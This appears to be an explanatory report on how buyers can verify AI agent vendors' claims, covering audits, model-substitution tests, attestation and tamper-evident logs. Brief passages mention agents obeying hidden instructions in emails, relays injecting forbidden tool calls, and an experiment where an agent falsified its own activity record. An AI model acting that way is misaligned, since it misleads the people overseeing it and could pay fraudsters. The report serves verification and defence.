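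But good procedures can still produce a faulty key, and an auditor who examines only the procedures can miss it. Audits of AI companies may well have the same weakness. For certificate authorities, part of the remedy takes little work. An auditor could compare the public key in each new certificate with the one that the hardware first generated, and then try to guess the private key. Either test would have exposed all eight of eMudhra's faulty keys.

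Outsiders could also have run the guessing test, because the certificates were public for almost 18 months, but nobody is known to have done so before Wayne. Sectigo had signed the keys without noticing the problem. A website's owner, such as a bank, has a reason to search the logs for its own name but had no particular reason to examine the keys of an Indian authority's unused intermediates.

Nine minutes after Mozilla's announcement, a reader named Arvid Vermote asked on its mailing list whether other authorities might be vulnerable. Anyone can check for this fault by trying the same 255 guesses on every published intermediate certificate that uses this kind of key.

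## What must a buyer of an AI agent take on trust today?

The furniture maker that bought an agent to pay its invoices has much less to examine than someone checking public certificates for weak keys. Before giving the agent access to its email and bank account, the company can examine the vendor's statements, some supporting documents and perhaps a free trial.

### Six claims about the invoice agent

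The furniture maker relies on six claims, some of which would be much easier to disprove than others:

| Claim | Evidence a vendor may offer | Could the furniture maker detect a falsehood? |
|---|---|---|
| Who operates the agent | A contract, company records, signed web requests | Usually, by checking the company register and the signatures |
| Which model runs | A model name in the settings or documentation | Rarely, unless the vendor uses special hardware to prove it |
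| What happens to the data | A privacy policy, a contract, an auditor's report | Hardly ever, because a secret copy leaves no trace on the customer's side |
| What the agent may do | Permission settings, an activity log | Yes, for actions that someone else also records, such as bank payments |
| How the vendor tested it | Test scores, the name of a testing firm | Only if it can repeat the tests |
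| What has gone wrong before | Security notices | Only if a victim or a researcher speaks out |

A claim also has to be precise before any evidence can contradict it. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) requires a claim to specify the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the records that would settle the claim and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict. Zhao's example of a claim that doesn't meet these requirements is "a person approves every external email", which leaves open what counts as approval, which months it covers and where an auditor should look.

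The vendor's promise about the €5,000 limit could pass if the vendor restated it as, for example, a claim that an employee approved every payment above €5,000 in March before the agent made it. The bank records the payments, and a separate system that the agent cannot alter records the approvals. A single €6,000 payment without a recorded approval would contradict the claim, provided the approval records are complete. If the system lost a day's approvals, nobody could tell whether that day's large payments had been approved. The agent's permission settings cannot replace these records because, as Zhao points out, a configuration shows only what an agent could do.

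### What vendors disclose

The AI Agent Index provides the broadest evidence on what agent vendors publish. Staufer and colleagues looked for 45 pieces of information about each of 30 agents, as of 31 December 2025, using public documents and correspondence with the companies. They did not test the agents' behaviour. They found no information for 227 of the 1,350 entries, or 17%.

The gaps were much larger for safety. Eight of the 45 items concern safety, testing and social impact, and 135 of the 240 entries for those items (56%) were blank across the 30 agents. Staufer and colleagues found no internal safety results for 25 agents and no information about outside testing for 23. They could document outside testing for only three: Claude, ChatGPT and OpenAI's programming agent Codex.

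Only four agents had their own system card, a document in which a developer describes a system's risks and how it tested for them. A card for the underlying model is a poor substitute. The model's developer may have tested how it answers questions, but the furniture maker needs to know what the model does when it can read a stranger's email and order a payment. According to the AI Agent Index website, only four of the 13 agents with the highest levels of autonomy had any published safety evaluation of the agent itself.

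Enterprise agents, the kind the furniture maker would probably buy, did worst. They lacked 66% of the safety information, compared with 44% for chat agents. HubSpot, for example, disclosed that a security firm had tried to break into its Breeze agents but published neither the method nor the results.

A blank entry is weak evidence of carelessness, because a vendor may test thoroughly and publish nothing. A completed entry shows only that the vendor made a statement. The companies had four weeks to correct the entries, and only four of the 30 made substantive comments. Staufer and colleagues also found security incidents or reported concerns for eight agents. The other 22 may have had none, or their vendors may have kept them quiet, as DigiNotar did. Certificate authorities must publicly report every breach of the rules, so an authority that reports none is implicitly claiming that it had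 none, which someone could disprove.

Most vendors also depend on what the developers of their models disclose. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 developers of foundation models, the general-purpose models on which other companies build products. A company earns one point for each of 100 indicators on which it discloses enough. Two researchers scored every answer separately and agreed 89% of the time.

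The average score was about 41, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each scored below 50, and nearly all the agents in the AI Agent Index run on their models.

The drop in scores since 2024 probably overstates the decline in openness. Wan and colleagues kept only nine of the earlier indicators unchanged, added 55 new ones and made some of the rest stricter. They also scored a different group of companies, and only seven prepared their own reports, compared with 14 the year before. The low scores are harder to dismiss, because IBM showed that a company can disclose almost everything on the list.

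Several of the gaps affect the furniture maker directly:

- Six of the 13 companies, including Amazon and Meta, did not publish a protocol for naming and retiring versions of their models. A vendor that builds on such a model may struggle to say exactly which version it is using.
- Only four companies tested their model for risks before release and published the results when they released it. IBM alone published enough for outsiders to repeat the tests.
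- No company disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the questions used to test the model. A model that has seen the answers can score well without being any better at the task.

The three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to businesses. Wan and colleagues suggest that business customers ask for more information because they take on some of the model's risks. That is plausible, but buyers of agents do not seem to benefit, since enterprise agents had the most gaps in the other index. A partial explanation from Staufer and colleagues is that enterprise platforms mostly treat safety as data security and compliance, and leave many of the safeguards to the customer.

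Both indexes describe products from 2025, and the companies have since released newer models. A buyer should check a vendor's current documents before counting an old gap against it.

### What happens to the data

Vendors are often vague about how they use data and how long they keep it. Cybernews, a technology news site, read the privacy policies of 500 AI companies in 36 countries. Brandsit's *Most AI companies do not explain how they use data* reports that 42% of the companies did not say whether they train AI on users' data, and another 21% gave vague answers. About 65% did not say clearly how long they keep data.

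*User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025) reviewed the policies of six large model developers and found that these, too, often lacked essential information. It also raised concerns about companies keeping chats indefinitely. Wan and colleagues found that the policies of Alibaba, Amazon, Google, Meta and xAI, among others, do not explain whether deleting data at a user's request also removes it from training material.

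The vendor that promised to delete the furniture maker's emails after 30 days may delete its own copy on time while the company that supplies the model keeps another. Business contracts often set stricter terms than public privacy policies, so the furniture maker should ask whether the deadline also binds the vendor's suppliers. These surveys measure only what companies wrote, so a company that clearly promised deletion and then kept everything would do well in all of them.

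### SOC 2 reports and ISO 42001 certificates

Vendors often respond to such doubts with a SOC 2 report, in which an accounting firm gives an opinion on a company's controls over its systems and data. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) sets the criteria. As in a WebTrust audit, the company describes its own system, and it chooses and pays the auditor. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on one date, and a Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, often six or 12 months.

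The AICPA's criteria fall into five categories: security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. Only security is required. According to Sensiba's *Key Elements of a SOC 2 Report*, cloud companies most often add availability and confidentiality.

That common choice omits processing integrity, the category closest to the furniture maker's main worry. The accounting firm Baker Tilly describes it as processing that is "complete, valid, accurate, timely, and authorized" to meet the company's objectives. Even if a report included this category, the auditor would measure the vendor against objectives the vendor had set. An auditor could also correctly find that only authorised employees can change the agent's software, even if the agent paid a forged invoice that same month.

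A SOC 2 report still has some value, because an auditor can check things a customer cannot see, such as who has access to customers' emails. But the buyer has to read the report, because the name alone guarantees little. In Linford & Co's *What Is SOC 2 Compliance?*, an auditor describes a vendor that wrote its own "SOC 2" and passed it off as real. A genuine report contains an independent opinion signed by a firm of certified public accountants.

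ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023, sets out how an organisation should manage the AI systems it develops or uses, for example by assigning responsibilities and assessing risks. An annex lists 38 controls, and a company states which of them apply to it. An outside body can then certify the company. A further standard, ISO/IEC 42006 (ISO, 2025), sets requirements for these certification bodies.

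CyberSaint's *What is ISO 42001 Certification?* says that the standard covers the organisation's management of AI, "not the safety of any individual model". A certified vendor should have a procedure for dealing with hidden instructions in emails, but the certificate does not show how often the agent obeys those instructions. Someone would have to test the agent to find out.

Both documents therefore have the weakness that eMudhra's audits exposed. SOC 2 reports are also harder for outsiders to examine than certificate authorities' audit reports, because companies normally share SOC 2 reports only with customers, prospects and business partners.

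### The accusations against Delve

In March 2026, an anonymous accuser alleged that Delve, a startup valued at $300 million, had been faking audit reports on a large scale. Delve sold software that used AI to prepare companies for SOC 2 and other audits. It promised results in days, though the process normally takes months.

The accusation appeared in DeepDelver's *Delve*, an article that links to a leaked spreadsheet and hundreds of leaked reports. It alleges that Delve's clients had web pages listing security measures that nobody had implemented. *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026), from the cybersecurity research firm IANS, summarises further allegations that Delve fabricated evidence and sent customers to audit firms that approved reports without proper checks. According to Captain Compliance's *The Delve Scandal*, Delve is also accused of writing the auditors'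 conclusions in advance.

According to the business blog Development Corporate, 99.8% of 494 SOC 2 reports contained the same standard text, including grammatical errors and nonsensical sentences.

Delve denies generating the reports and attributes their similarities to standard industry templates, and its chief executive called the source a hacker, according to WeMoral's *Delve sold fake compliance then called the whistleblower a hacker*. The startup investor Y Combinator has cut ties with Delve. WeMoral also mentions a class action.

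Delve's explanation could account for much of the shared text. Audit opinions follow prescribed wording, so two honest reports can look very similar. Shared mistakes suggest nobody read the text carefully, but a bad template could also explain them. The more serious allegations are that Delve invented evidence and wrote conclusions before an auditor had looked at anything. Templates would not explain either allegation, and the wording of the reports cannot prove them. Someone would have to compare the reports with what the clients had done. The accuser is anonymous, which makes the account harder to assess, but others can check part of it against the leaked documents.

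The companies that used Delve may have been deceived too. IANS warns that if the certifications are flawed, companies that relied on them may be liable. According to Inc., several clients announced that they were moving to Delve's competitors, including Wispr Flow, which makes dictation software, and 11x, which sells AI sales agents.

Even if Delve is innocent, the case shows how hard a false SOC 2 report would be to notice. Each customer normally sees one vendor's report, and one report with standard wording looks fine. The pattern became visible only when someone leaked hundreds of reports. Investigators found WoSign's 62 suspicious certificates without a leak, by comparing public records. A public list of SOC 2 reports that gave only the company, the auditor and the dates would reveal no security secrets, but it might show that a small audit firm had signed an implausible number of reports.

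### Signed requests

The identity of an agent's operator is the easiest of the six claims to prove, and it also matters to the websites the agent visits. Suppose the furniture maker's agent orders screws from an online shop, which receives the request from an unfamiliar computer. Visiting software traditionally identifies itself with a line of text called a user-agent string, which anyone can copy.

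Staufer and colleagues found that only seven of the 30 agents published stable user-agent strings and internet addresses that a website could check. Six used strings like those of an ordinary Chrome browser, so their visits looked human. In one dispute over this practice, Amazon threatened the AI company Perplexity with legal action because Perplexity's Comet browser did not identify itself as an agent.

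Web Bot Auth, a proposed internet standard, replaces the line of text with a digital signature:

1. The vendor publishes a public key at a fixed address on its own domain.
2. The agent's software signs the name of the site it is visiting and the times between which the signature is valid. It sends the signature with its request.
3. The shop fetches the public key from the vendor's domain and checks the signature.

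A thief who copies a signed request cannot use it on another site or after it expires. At the end of 2025, ChatGPT Agent was the only product in the AI Agent Index that signed its requests this way.

Payment networks have added their own checks. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, announced in October 2025, uses similar signatures and lets a shop confirm that Visa has approved the agent. Mastercard's Agent Pay registers agents and gives them a token to use instead of the customer's card number. A shop can then tell a registered agent from an unknown program testing stolen cards.

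A valid signature shows which vendor's agent sent the request, but not whether the furniture maker wanted the screws. If a fraudster hides an instruction in an email and the agent obeys it, the agent will sign the resulting order like any other. Staufer and colleagues found documented weaknesses to such hidden instructions in two of the five browser agents they examined.

Knowing which company an agent comes from is still useful after something goes wrong, because the shop can complain to that company and block its agents without blocking everyone else's. A vendor whose agents use a stable, verifiable name also has a reputation to lose.

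### Agent passports

Certificate authorities now sell credentials that contain more than a name. DigiCert, the company that took over Symantec's certificate business, offers an "AI Agent Passport". According to DigiCert's *AI Agent Trust Overview*, a sales page, a passport can record the following:

- the organisation that owns the agent and a named person who is responsible for it
- the systems the agent may use and the operations it may perform there
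- how sensitive the data it handles may be
- the policies that govern its behaviour
- when its authorisation expires

From the passport alone, a shop could learn what the owner intended but not what the agent does. DigiCert also sells a checkpoint that intercepts an agent's traffic, compares each action with the passport and can end the session. If the furniture maker sent every payment order through this checkpoint and the passport included the €5,000 limit, the agent could not exceed the limit even if a fraudster had taken control of it.

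This protection works only if all of the agent's actions pass through the checkpoint and a program can apply the policy to each action separately. A program can easily check an amount, but a rule against obeying fraudsters is much harder to apply. For example, a forged invoice for €4,000 from an approved supplier's hacked email account would meet every condition in the passport.

If the furniture maker runs the checkpoint, it can see for itself which actions the checkpoint blocked. Otherwise, it has to take the vendor's word for that too.

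### Did stronger identity make websites safer?

Certificate authorities have sold a stronger form of identity before, in Extended Validation certificates. For years, browsers showed the company's name next to the web address of a site with one of these certificates, often in green. Sellers presented the name as a sign that customers could trust the site.

In 2017 the security researcher Ian Carroll tested how reliably the company name on a certificate identifies a business. He registered a company in Kentucky called "Stripe, Inc", the same name as the payments company incorporated in Delaware. This was lawful because company names have to be unique only within a state. Comodo then issued him an Extended Validation certificate. The registration and the certificate together cost him about $177.

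Visitors to Carroll's site saw the name "Stripe, Inc" in their browsers. Apple's Safari made the confusion worse by showing the company's name instead of the web address, which would have given visitors a clue. Carroll did not use the site to deceive anyone, and Comodo later revoked the certificate. But Comodo had apparently done its checks properly, and the certificate was accurate because Carroll controlled a real company called Stripe, Inc.

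The displayed names do not seem to have influenced users much either. *The Web's Identity Crisis* (Thompson, Shelton and colleagues, 2019) reports a large Google experiment in which Chrome stopped showing the company's name to some users. Most measures of their behavior on the sites stayed the same. This is better evidence than a survey because people were using real websites and did not know that anyone was studying their reaction. In autumn 2019, Chrome and Firefox moved the company's name from the address bar to a panel that users have to open.

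Some evidence points the other way. Research from Georgia Tech, which Sectigo publicised in 2019, found that websites with Extended Validation certificates were very rarely linked to online crime. The checks may have deterred some criminals, because they cost money and leave a trail of company records. But a criminal could get a basic certificate for free, with the same padlock, and had little reason to apply for the expensive kind. The low crime rate may therefore reflect who applied for the certificates and be only weak evidence that having one made a company behave better.

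Agent passports could have an advantage here because software can check a name every time. A shop's system could refuse every agent without a passport, whereas few people looked at the green company name in their browser. But the software would still have to tell apart companies with the same name, such as "Stripe, Inc". A fraudster who lawfully registered a company under the timber supplier's name in another jurisdiction could probably get an accurate passport for an agent that sends the furniture maker false invoices.

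## Can a vendor prove which model and software it is running?

An agent passport can correctly identify the furniture maker's agent even if the vendor has replaced the model inside it. The vendor promised a specific version of a model, but the furniture maker cannot see the server it runs on, and whoever controls that server can change what runs there while keeping the old name.

A language model consists mostly of weights, billions of numbers that its developer sets during training. A server loads the weights into a program that produces the answers, and the agent's vendor adds a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that customers normally don't see. Changing the weights, the program or the system prompt can change how the agent treats a suspicious invoice. A vendor may make such a change for a good reason, such as closing a security hole, or to save money. A smaller model costs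 less to run, as does the same model with its weights stored less precisely (quantization).

### Changes behind an unchanged name

On 29 January 2026, Together AI, which runs other developers' models for its customers, redirected requests for one Mistral model to an entirely different one. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) reports noticing the change from the answers alone and then finding it in Together's public changelog. The replacement was larger, so this was probably not an attempt to save money. Programmers who read the changelog would have known about the switch, but their own customers probably would not.

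Other changes came without notice. Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, ran with altered system prompts on three occasions in 2025. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) recounts that Grok's makers blamed rogue employees for two of them and a bad update for the third. The same year, faults in Anthropic's infrastructure made Claude's answers worse. They went unnoticed for weeks, although at the peak they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. A vendor can therefore break its promise about the model without knowing it.

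The 2025 study measured how common such changes are by tracking 189 endpoints (an endpoint is one model as offered by one provider) every hour for more than four months. The researchers sent each endpoint the letter "x" and recorded the probabilities the model assigned to various first words of a reply. These probabilities always fluctuate a little, but a lasting jump means something has changed. The researchers found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in models whose weights are public. When they asked some of the providers about earlier jumps, Lambda and Nebius AI would not share details, and xAI and Fireworks AI did not reply. A jump does not show what changed, because new hardware can cause one, just as a new model can.

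Only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a marketplace for models, disclosed these probabilities, so the 2026 study used only the text of the replies. It searched for prompts where two possible first words are almost equally likely, so that even a tiny change to the model makes one of them more likely. Eight of 53 endpoints changed in 23 days. Hourly checks would cost about $0.52 per endpoint per year on average. But this method compares a service only with its own past, so it would not reveal that a vendor had used the wrong model from the first day.

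### Comparing a service with the real model

Checking a model's identity requires a genuine copy for comparison. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) made this comparison for Llama models. Meta publishes their weights, so anyone with enough computing power can run the originals.

A model usually gives a different answer each time it receives the same prompt, so a single mismatch doesn't show that two models differ. The researchers collected many answers to the same prompts from the original model and the service, then counted how often two answers had the same token (a word or part of a word) in the same position. Suppose two answers from the original agree in 20 of 50 positions on average, and so do two answers from the service. If an answer from the original and an answer from the service agree in only 12 on average, the models probably differ. The test adds the two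 averages within each source and subtracts twice the average between them, which gives 20 + 20 − 2 × 12 = 16. The result should be close to zero if the models are identical.

To judge whether 16 is large, the tester can shuffle all the answers into two random piles, recalculate the score, and repeat this perhaps a thousand times. If fewer than 5% of the shuffled scores are as high as the real one, chance is an unlikely explanation.

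Gao and colleagues first tried the test on models they had altered themselves. It had a median detection rate of 77.4% with about ten answers to each of 25 prompts. In the summer of 2024 they ran it on 31 commercial Llama endpoints, at a cost of less than a dollar each, and it flagged 11 as different from Meta's weights. The test's 5% false-alarm rate would account for one or two of those.

A difference does not prove fraud, because the provider may have quantized the model or made a mistake in its settings. But some endpoints differed from the original more than another model would have, so their customers got unfaithful answers even if the cause was innocent.

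### Resellers

Substitution seems to be more common among resellers. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied unofficial services that sell access to well-known models, often at a discount or in countries where the developers do not sell. It found that researchers had used 17 such services for 187 academic papers.

The team tested eight models at each of three popular resellers. It used a fingerprinting tool that sends a set of questions and finds the known model whose answers are most similar. Of the 24 endpoints, 11 matched the wrong model. One endpoint sold as OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini most resembled Qwen2.5-7B, a small model that anyone can download. In a trial on endpoints the team had set up itself, the tool wrongly flagged 3% of the honest ones. At that rate, it would wrongly flag fewer than one of 24 honest endpoints on average. The error rate on the real market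 could be higher, because the trial covered only three models and three kinds of substitution.

A fingerprint match did not guarantee quality. Gemini-2.5-flash answered 84% of a set of medical exam questions correctly through Google's own service, but only about 37% through each of the three resellers. The fingerprinting tool still identified all three versions as Gemini-2.5-flash. The resellers may have altered the requests or the settings, or the tool may have been wrong.

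*What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, November 2026) reports tests of 20 relays, services that pass requests on to GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 or both. The researchers asked questions that the real models nearly always answer correctly and cheaper ones often get wrong. Seven of the ten relays that undercut the official price gave suspiciously different results for at least one model, compared with two of the ten that charged the official price or more. This suggests that a low price is a warning sign, but with only 20 relays the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.07). The results were also unstable. When the researchers repeated the test 11 to 18 days later, seven of 35 combinations of relay and model had changed from suspicious to normal or the reverse.

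The most worrying finding for agents is that four relays sent back instructions to use a tool when the request had forbidden it. The researchers did not carry out the instructions, and no such instructions appeared in the second round. In the furniture maker's system, though, a tool instruction could be a payment order. The vendor's own software should check every instruction against the agent's permissions, even if the vendor trusts the model's supplier.

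### When only some answers are false

A provider can get past most of these tests by cheating only some of the time. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, mixed answers from a full-precision model with answers from its quantized version. When a fifth came from the quantized version, Gao and colleagues' test flagged the mixture about as often as it would flag an honest service. Cai and colleagues point out that a provider could recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the real model. Asking the model for its name is even less useful, because a system prompt can tell it to give a false one.

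How much substitution a test can detect depends on how similar the two models are. Wu and colleagues simulated a provider that sells GPT-6 Astra and secretly answers some requests with a cheaper model. They used either Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-6 Luna, a close relative of Astra, and counted how many of the simulated mixtures their test flagged:

| Share of false answers | Flagged with Claude Haiku 4.5 | Flagged with GPT-6 Luna |
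|---|---|---|
| 10% | 47.1% | 0% |
| 25% | 100% | 4.0% |
| 50% | 100% | 77.7% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% |

These figures are probably optimistic, since the researchers chose the questions partly because cheap models like these got them wrong. A provider could apparently replace a quarter of Astra's answers with Luna's and almost never be caught.

Newer tests do better, such as the one TokenRhythm Technologies describes in *API-TAIL* (2026). The tester runs a genuine copy of the model and measures how surprising each answer would be if that model had written it. An honest provider's settings tend to make all the answers somewhat more or less surprising, so the test corrects for this shift, then counts the answers that still look very unusual. With 200 requests, costing less than $0.16, it detected a 10% substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 trials, while older tests under the same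 conditions never did. No honest endpoint triggered an alarm in more than 6.9% of the simulated audits. But in one trial the substitute was the previous version of the same model, and the test missed it every time.

This method works only if the tester has the model's weights. Nobody outside OpenAI or Anthropic has the weights of GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5, so a tester can compare a reseller's answers only with those of the official service. That comparison would not detect a change the developer itself made to the model.

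Evidence is mixed on whether quantization can be detected from a model's answers. Cai and colleagues trained classifiers to tell a model's answers from those of its quantized version, but the classifiers did no better than chance. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) compared endpoints that served the same model at different precision, and reports telling them apart perfectly for one model but only moderately well for another. However, the endpoints in each pair belonged to different providers, so the test may have detected some other difference between them.

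Agents complicate this further because vendors give them long system prompts that change how they write. According to *AgentProv* (2026), a text-based test can therefore flag an honest provider as cheating. It proposes checking which tools the model chooses in a given situation.

### How remote attestation works

All of these tests infer what is running from how it behaves. Remote attestation, a statement signed by a processor about which software it is running, offers more direct evidence. If the furniture maker's vendor used it, the process would look roughly like this:

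1. The vendor publishes the hash of its server software, and preferably the software too.
2. When a server starts, its processor hashes the software as it loads. Engineers call the result a measurement. The processor also keeps the program's memory encrypted, so that the server's operator cannot read or alter it.
3. The program creates a key pair and keeps the private key in the protected memory.
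4. The furniture maker's computer sends the server a random number.
5. The processor signs the measurement, the random number and the program's public key, using a key that the chip's manufacturer has certified.
6. The furniture maker's computer checks the signature through a chain of certificates that ends at the manufacturer, and compares the measurement with the published hash.
7. If everything matches, it encrypts the invoice with the program's public key and sends it.

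The random number stops the vendor from reusing an old statement. Without the key, the vendor could still show the customer a statement from a properly configured server and then process the invoice on a different one.

The measurement also has to cover the model's weights. The server software can hash the weights before loading them and refuse to start if the hash is wrong. A hash identifies the weights without revealing them, so the developer can keep its model secret. A customer could still confirm that today's model is the same as yesterday's, or the same as the one an outside laboratory tested.

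This protection slows the server modestly. Cai and colleagues ran a small Llama model on an Nvidia H100 processor with and without it. With 64 requests at a time, the protected server produced about 3% less text per second and took 16% longer to start each answer. With a single request, it produced about 15% less text per second. A commercial service usually handles many requests at once, so the 3% figure is more relevant. The slowdown could be different for larger models that need several processors.

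### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple's Private Cloud Compute, announced in 2024, is the closest existing equivalent of certificate logging. It handles AI requests too demanding for an iPhone or Mac. Apple records the measurement of every production version of the server software in a public log that it can only add to. Before sending a request, a device checks the server's attestation against the log, and it encrypts the request only for servers whose software is listed.

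The device does what a browser does when it rejects an unlogged certificate. If Apple or an intruder ran a version of the software that copied users' requests, the device would refuse to send it anything unless that version was in the log, where researchers could find it.

Apple also publishes the software, so researchers can compare each release with its entry in the log, run it on a Mac and look for flaws. Apple pays rewards for serious ones. It has released the source code of some components, but researchers have to study the rest as compiled programs, which is slower and makes a well-hidden flaw easier to miss. Apple allows itself up to 90 days to publish a release after logging it, so a bad version could be in use for weeks before anyone outside the company could study it.

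This design provides some evidence about deletion. Apple says its servers delete each request after answering it, and a researcher can check whether the published software has any way of storing the request or sending it elsewhere. The furniture maker's vendor would find this harder to copy because its software must store purchase orders and past invoices for the agent to use. Researchers would have to establish that the software deletes every copy after 30 days.

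Apple has more control over this system than any browser maker has over certificates. It designs the processors, writes the server software, runs the log and makes the devices that do the checking. Certificate authorities, log operators and browser makers are mostly separate companies, and each has some reason to expose the others' mistakes. If Apple weakened its own rules, only outside researchers could object.

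### Similar services

The messaging app Signal used the same idea on a smaller scale in 2017. It let a user's phone confirm which program was running on Signal's server before uploading the user's contacts for matching.

Meta announced a comparable system, called Private Processing, for AI features in WhatsApp in April 2025. The app checks the server's measurement against a list kept by an outside party, and Meta said it would make the software available to researchers. Google introduced Private AI Compute in November 2025 and published a review by the security company NCC Group. A commissioned review is useful, but it covers only the version the reviewers saw, while a public log covers every version.

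Smaller companies have gone further in some respects. Tinfoil, for example, runs models with public weights on attested hardware and publishes the source code of its server software. A customer can build the program from the source and check that its measurement matches the one the hardware reports. This requires a reproducible build, meaning the same source code always produces an identical program.

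These services mostly answer questions or summarise text. An agent that pays invoices also needs access to an email system and a bank, and it may rely on a model that another company runs. The vendor can attest only to the software on its own servers. If that software sends each invoice to an outside model, the furniture maker needs a second attestation from the model's developer to avoid going back to relying on a name alone.

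### What an attestation leaves open

A valid attestation shows that a server is running known software, but not that the software is any good. eMudhra's staff followed their script when they generated eight keys that anyone could guess. If a processor had attested that script, the measurement would have matched and the keys would have been just as weak. Similarly, a vendor could prove exactly which model and program handle the furniture maker's invoices, and the agent could still obey a fraudster's hidden instruction.

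Attestation also covers only what someone thought to measure. According to Zhao, supporting the claim that a deployed agent is the documented one requires matching the model's version, the definitions of the tools and each control around them, such as the step where a person approves a payment. The furniture maker's €5,000 limit is one of those controls. If the vendor keeps it in a settings file outside the measured software, someone could raise it to €50,000 without changing the measurement. Draft guidance from NIST, the American standards agency, does not yet address this, because it covers documentation only for datasets and models and leaves whole systems for later.

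If a relay between the customer and the server can read the traffic, it could also change a correct answer on the way back. The measured program can prevent this by signing its answers. Wu and colleagues also describe designs in which the relay itself runs on attested hardware.

Attestation moves trust to the chip manufacturer, as Cai and colleagues acknowledge. Anyone who obtained the manufacturer's signing keys could produce valid attestations for software that was not running. The manufacturer is in much the same position as a certificate authority, and customers have little choice but to accept its root certificate.

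This trust has limits. In 2025, academic researchers with physical access to a server and fairly cheap equipment defeated the memory protection of the main Intel and AMD server chips. In some cases they recovered keys that sign attestations, which would let an attacker forge statements. The manufacturers replied that they had not designed these features to withstand physical attacks. Apple's service uses Apple's own processors, which the experiments did not test.

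A remote attacker could not carry out such an attack, but the server's owner could, which is a problem if attestation is meant to check on the owner. A vendor can reduce the risk by renting protected servers from a large cloud company, because it would then need help from someone inside the data centre to cheat. The furniture maker would have to trust the cloud company's guards and locks, which are the kind of thing auditors inspect.

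Even with these weaknesses, attestation makes secret substitution much harder. A vendor can currently switch to a cheaper model by editing a settings file. To do so undetected under attestation, it would have to tamper with hardware and forge signatures, which its employees could hardly mistake for a routine change.

### Signing the model

An attestation can show that a server loaded weights with a certain hash, but the customer still needs to know which model that hash belongs to. Model signing provides this information. The developer hashes each of the model's files and signs a list of the hashes. Anyone who receives the files can hash them again and compare the results with the list.

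The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, released version 1.0 of a tool for signing models in April 2025. The tool can record signatures in a public log, so a developer can notice if someone else signs a model in its name. Signing takes little effort, because the developer does it once per release and calculating the hashes takes little time compared with training or running the model.

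A signature alone mainly protects people who download a model, because it does not show which files a remote server has loaded. With both a signature and attestation, a customer can trace an answer to a server, the server to a set of weights, and the weights to the developer.

### Proving the calculation

Cryptography could in principle remove the need to trust a chip maker. The provider publishes a commitment to its weights, which works much like a hash. With each answer, it sends a proof that the answer came from running those weights on the customer's request. Checking the proof is much less work than repeating the calculation, and nobody can in practice produce a valid proof for a different model. In a zero-knowledge proof, the customer learns nothing about the weights.

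Most of the computing goes into producing the proof. Chauvin and colleagues cite zkLLM, a 2024 system that needed several minutes to prove one result from a model with 13 billion weights, though the proof was only about 200 kilobytes. They consider this too much computing for a busy service. If the furniture maker's agent called its model 20 times per invoice and each proof took five minutes, the proofs for one invoice would take 100 minutes of computing. Many current models are also much larger than 13 billion weights. TOPLOC, a 2025 method, needs far less computing because it checks a compact fingerprint of the calculation instead of proving every step, but it also needs the provider's cooperation.

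A customer could save money by asking for proofs of only a few answers, chosen at random after the provider has committed to all of them. If the provider used a cheaper model for 10% of requests, 50 random checks would have about a 99.5% chance (1 − 0.9⁵⁰) of catching it. Random checks would work well against routine cheating, but they would probably miss a provider that swapped the model for a single important request, just as an auditor's 3% sample would probably miss a single false certificate.

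*IMMACULATE* (2026) proposes an auditing system based on such proofs. The system is meant to keep the model secret and place little burden on honest providers. The paper treats overcharging as an even more serious threat than substitution. Providers bill by the token, and a false token count leaves no trace in the answer.

Wu and colleagues found that five relays reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official service did for identical requests. At one relay, they could compare the account balance before and after, and it had charged for the extra tokens. They could not tell whether that relay had added hidden text to the requests or inflated the count.

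## Can an agent's actions be recorded so that outsiders can check them?

Even if the vendor can prove which model and software handled the furniture maker's invoices, the furniture maker still needs to know what the agent did with its bank account. Most agents keep an activity log, but the vendor usually controls the software that writes it.

*Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examines 16 frameworks for building agents. None keeps a record that an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) reviews the documentation of 11 tools for tracing what agents do and finds none that would reveal whether someone had altered a stored record.

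Gaps in these records can be unintentional. SWE-agent, a widely used programming agent, accepts only one tool call at a time. When a model sent several in one reply, SWE-agent rejected the reply and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. In one set of tests, this and a similar fault affected 19 of 28 runs. The records of those runs contained only true information but gave no sign that anything was missing.

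A hash chain, in which each entry includes the hash of the one before, can pass verification even when the agent's record is false. Dai and colleagues had an agent omit a message from its own record or invent one in each of 28 runs, then seal the record with a hash chain. The chain verified all 28 times because the record was already false when the agent sealed it.

### Four designs

Several designs published in 2026 apply the methods of certificate logs to agents. The main difference between them is who writes the record.

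*Right to History* (Zhang, 2026) argues that people are entitled to a complete record of what agents do on their computers. Zhang's program, PunkGo, runs on the user's machine, checks each action against the agent's permissions and adds it to a Merkle tree. The agent carries out the action itself and reports the result, so PunkGo records what the agent claims to have done. PunkGo also cannot stop someone with full control of the machine from rebuilding the tree. If the agent ran on the vendor's server, the vendor would have that control.

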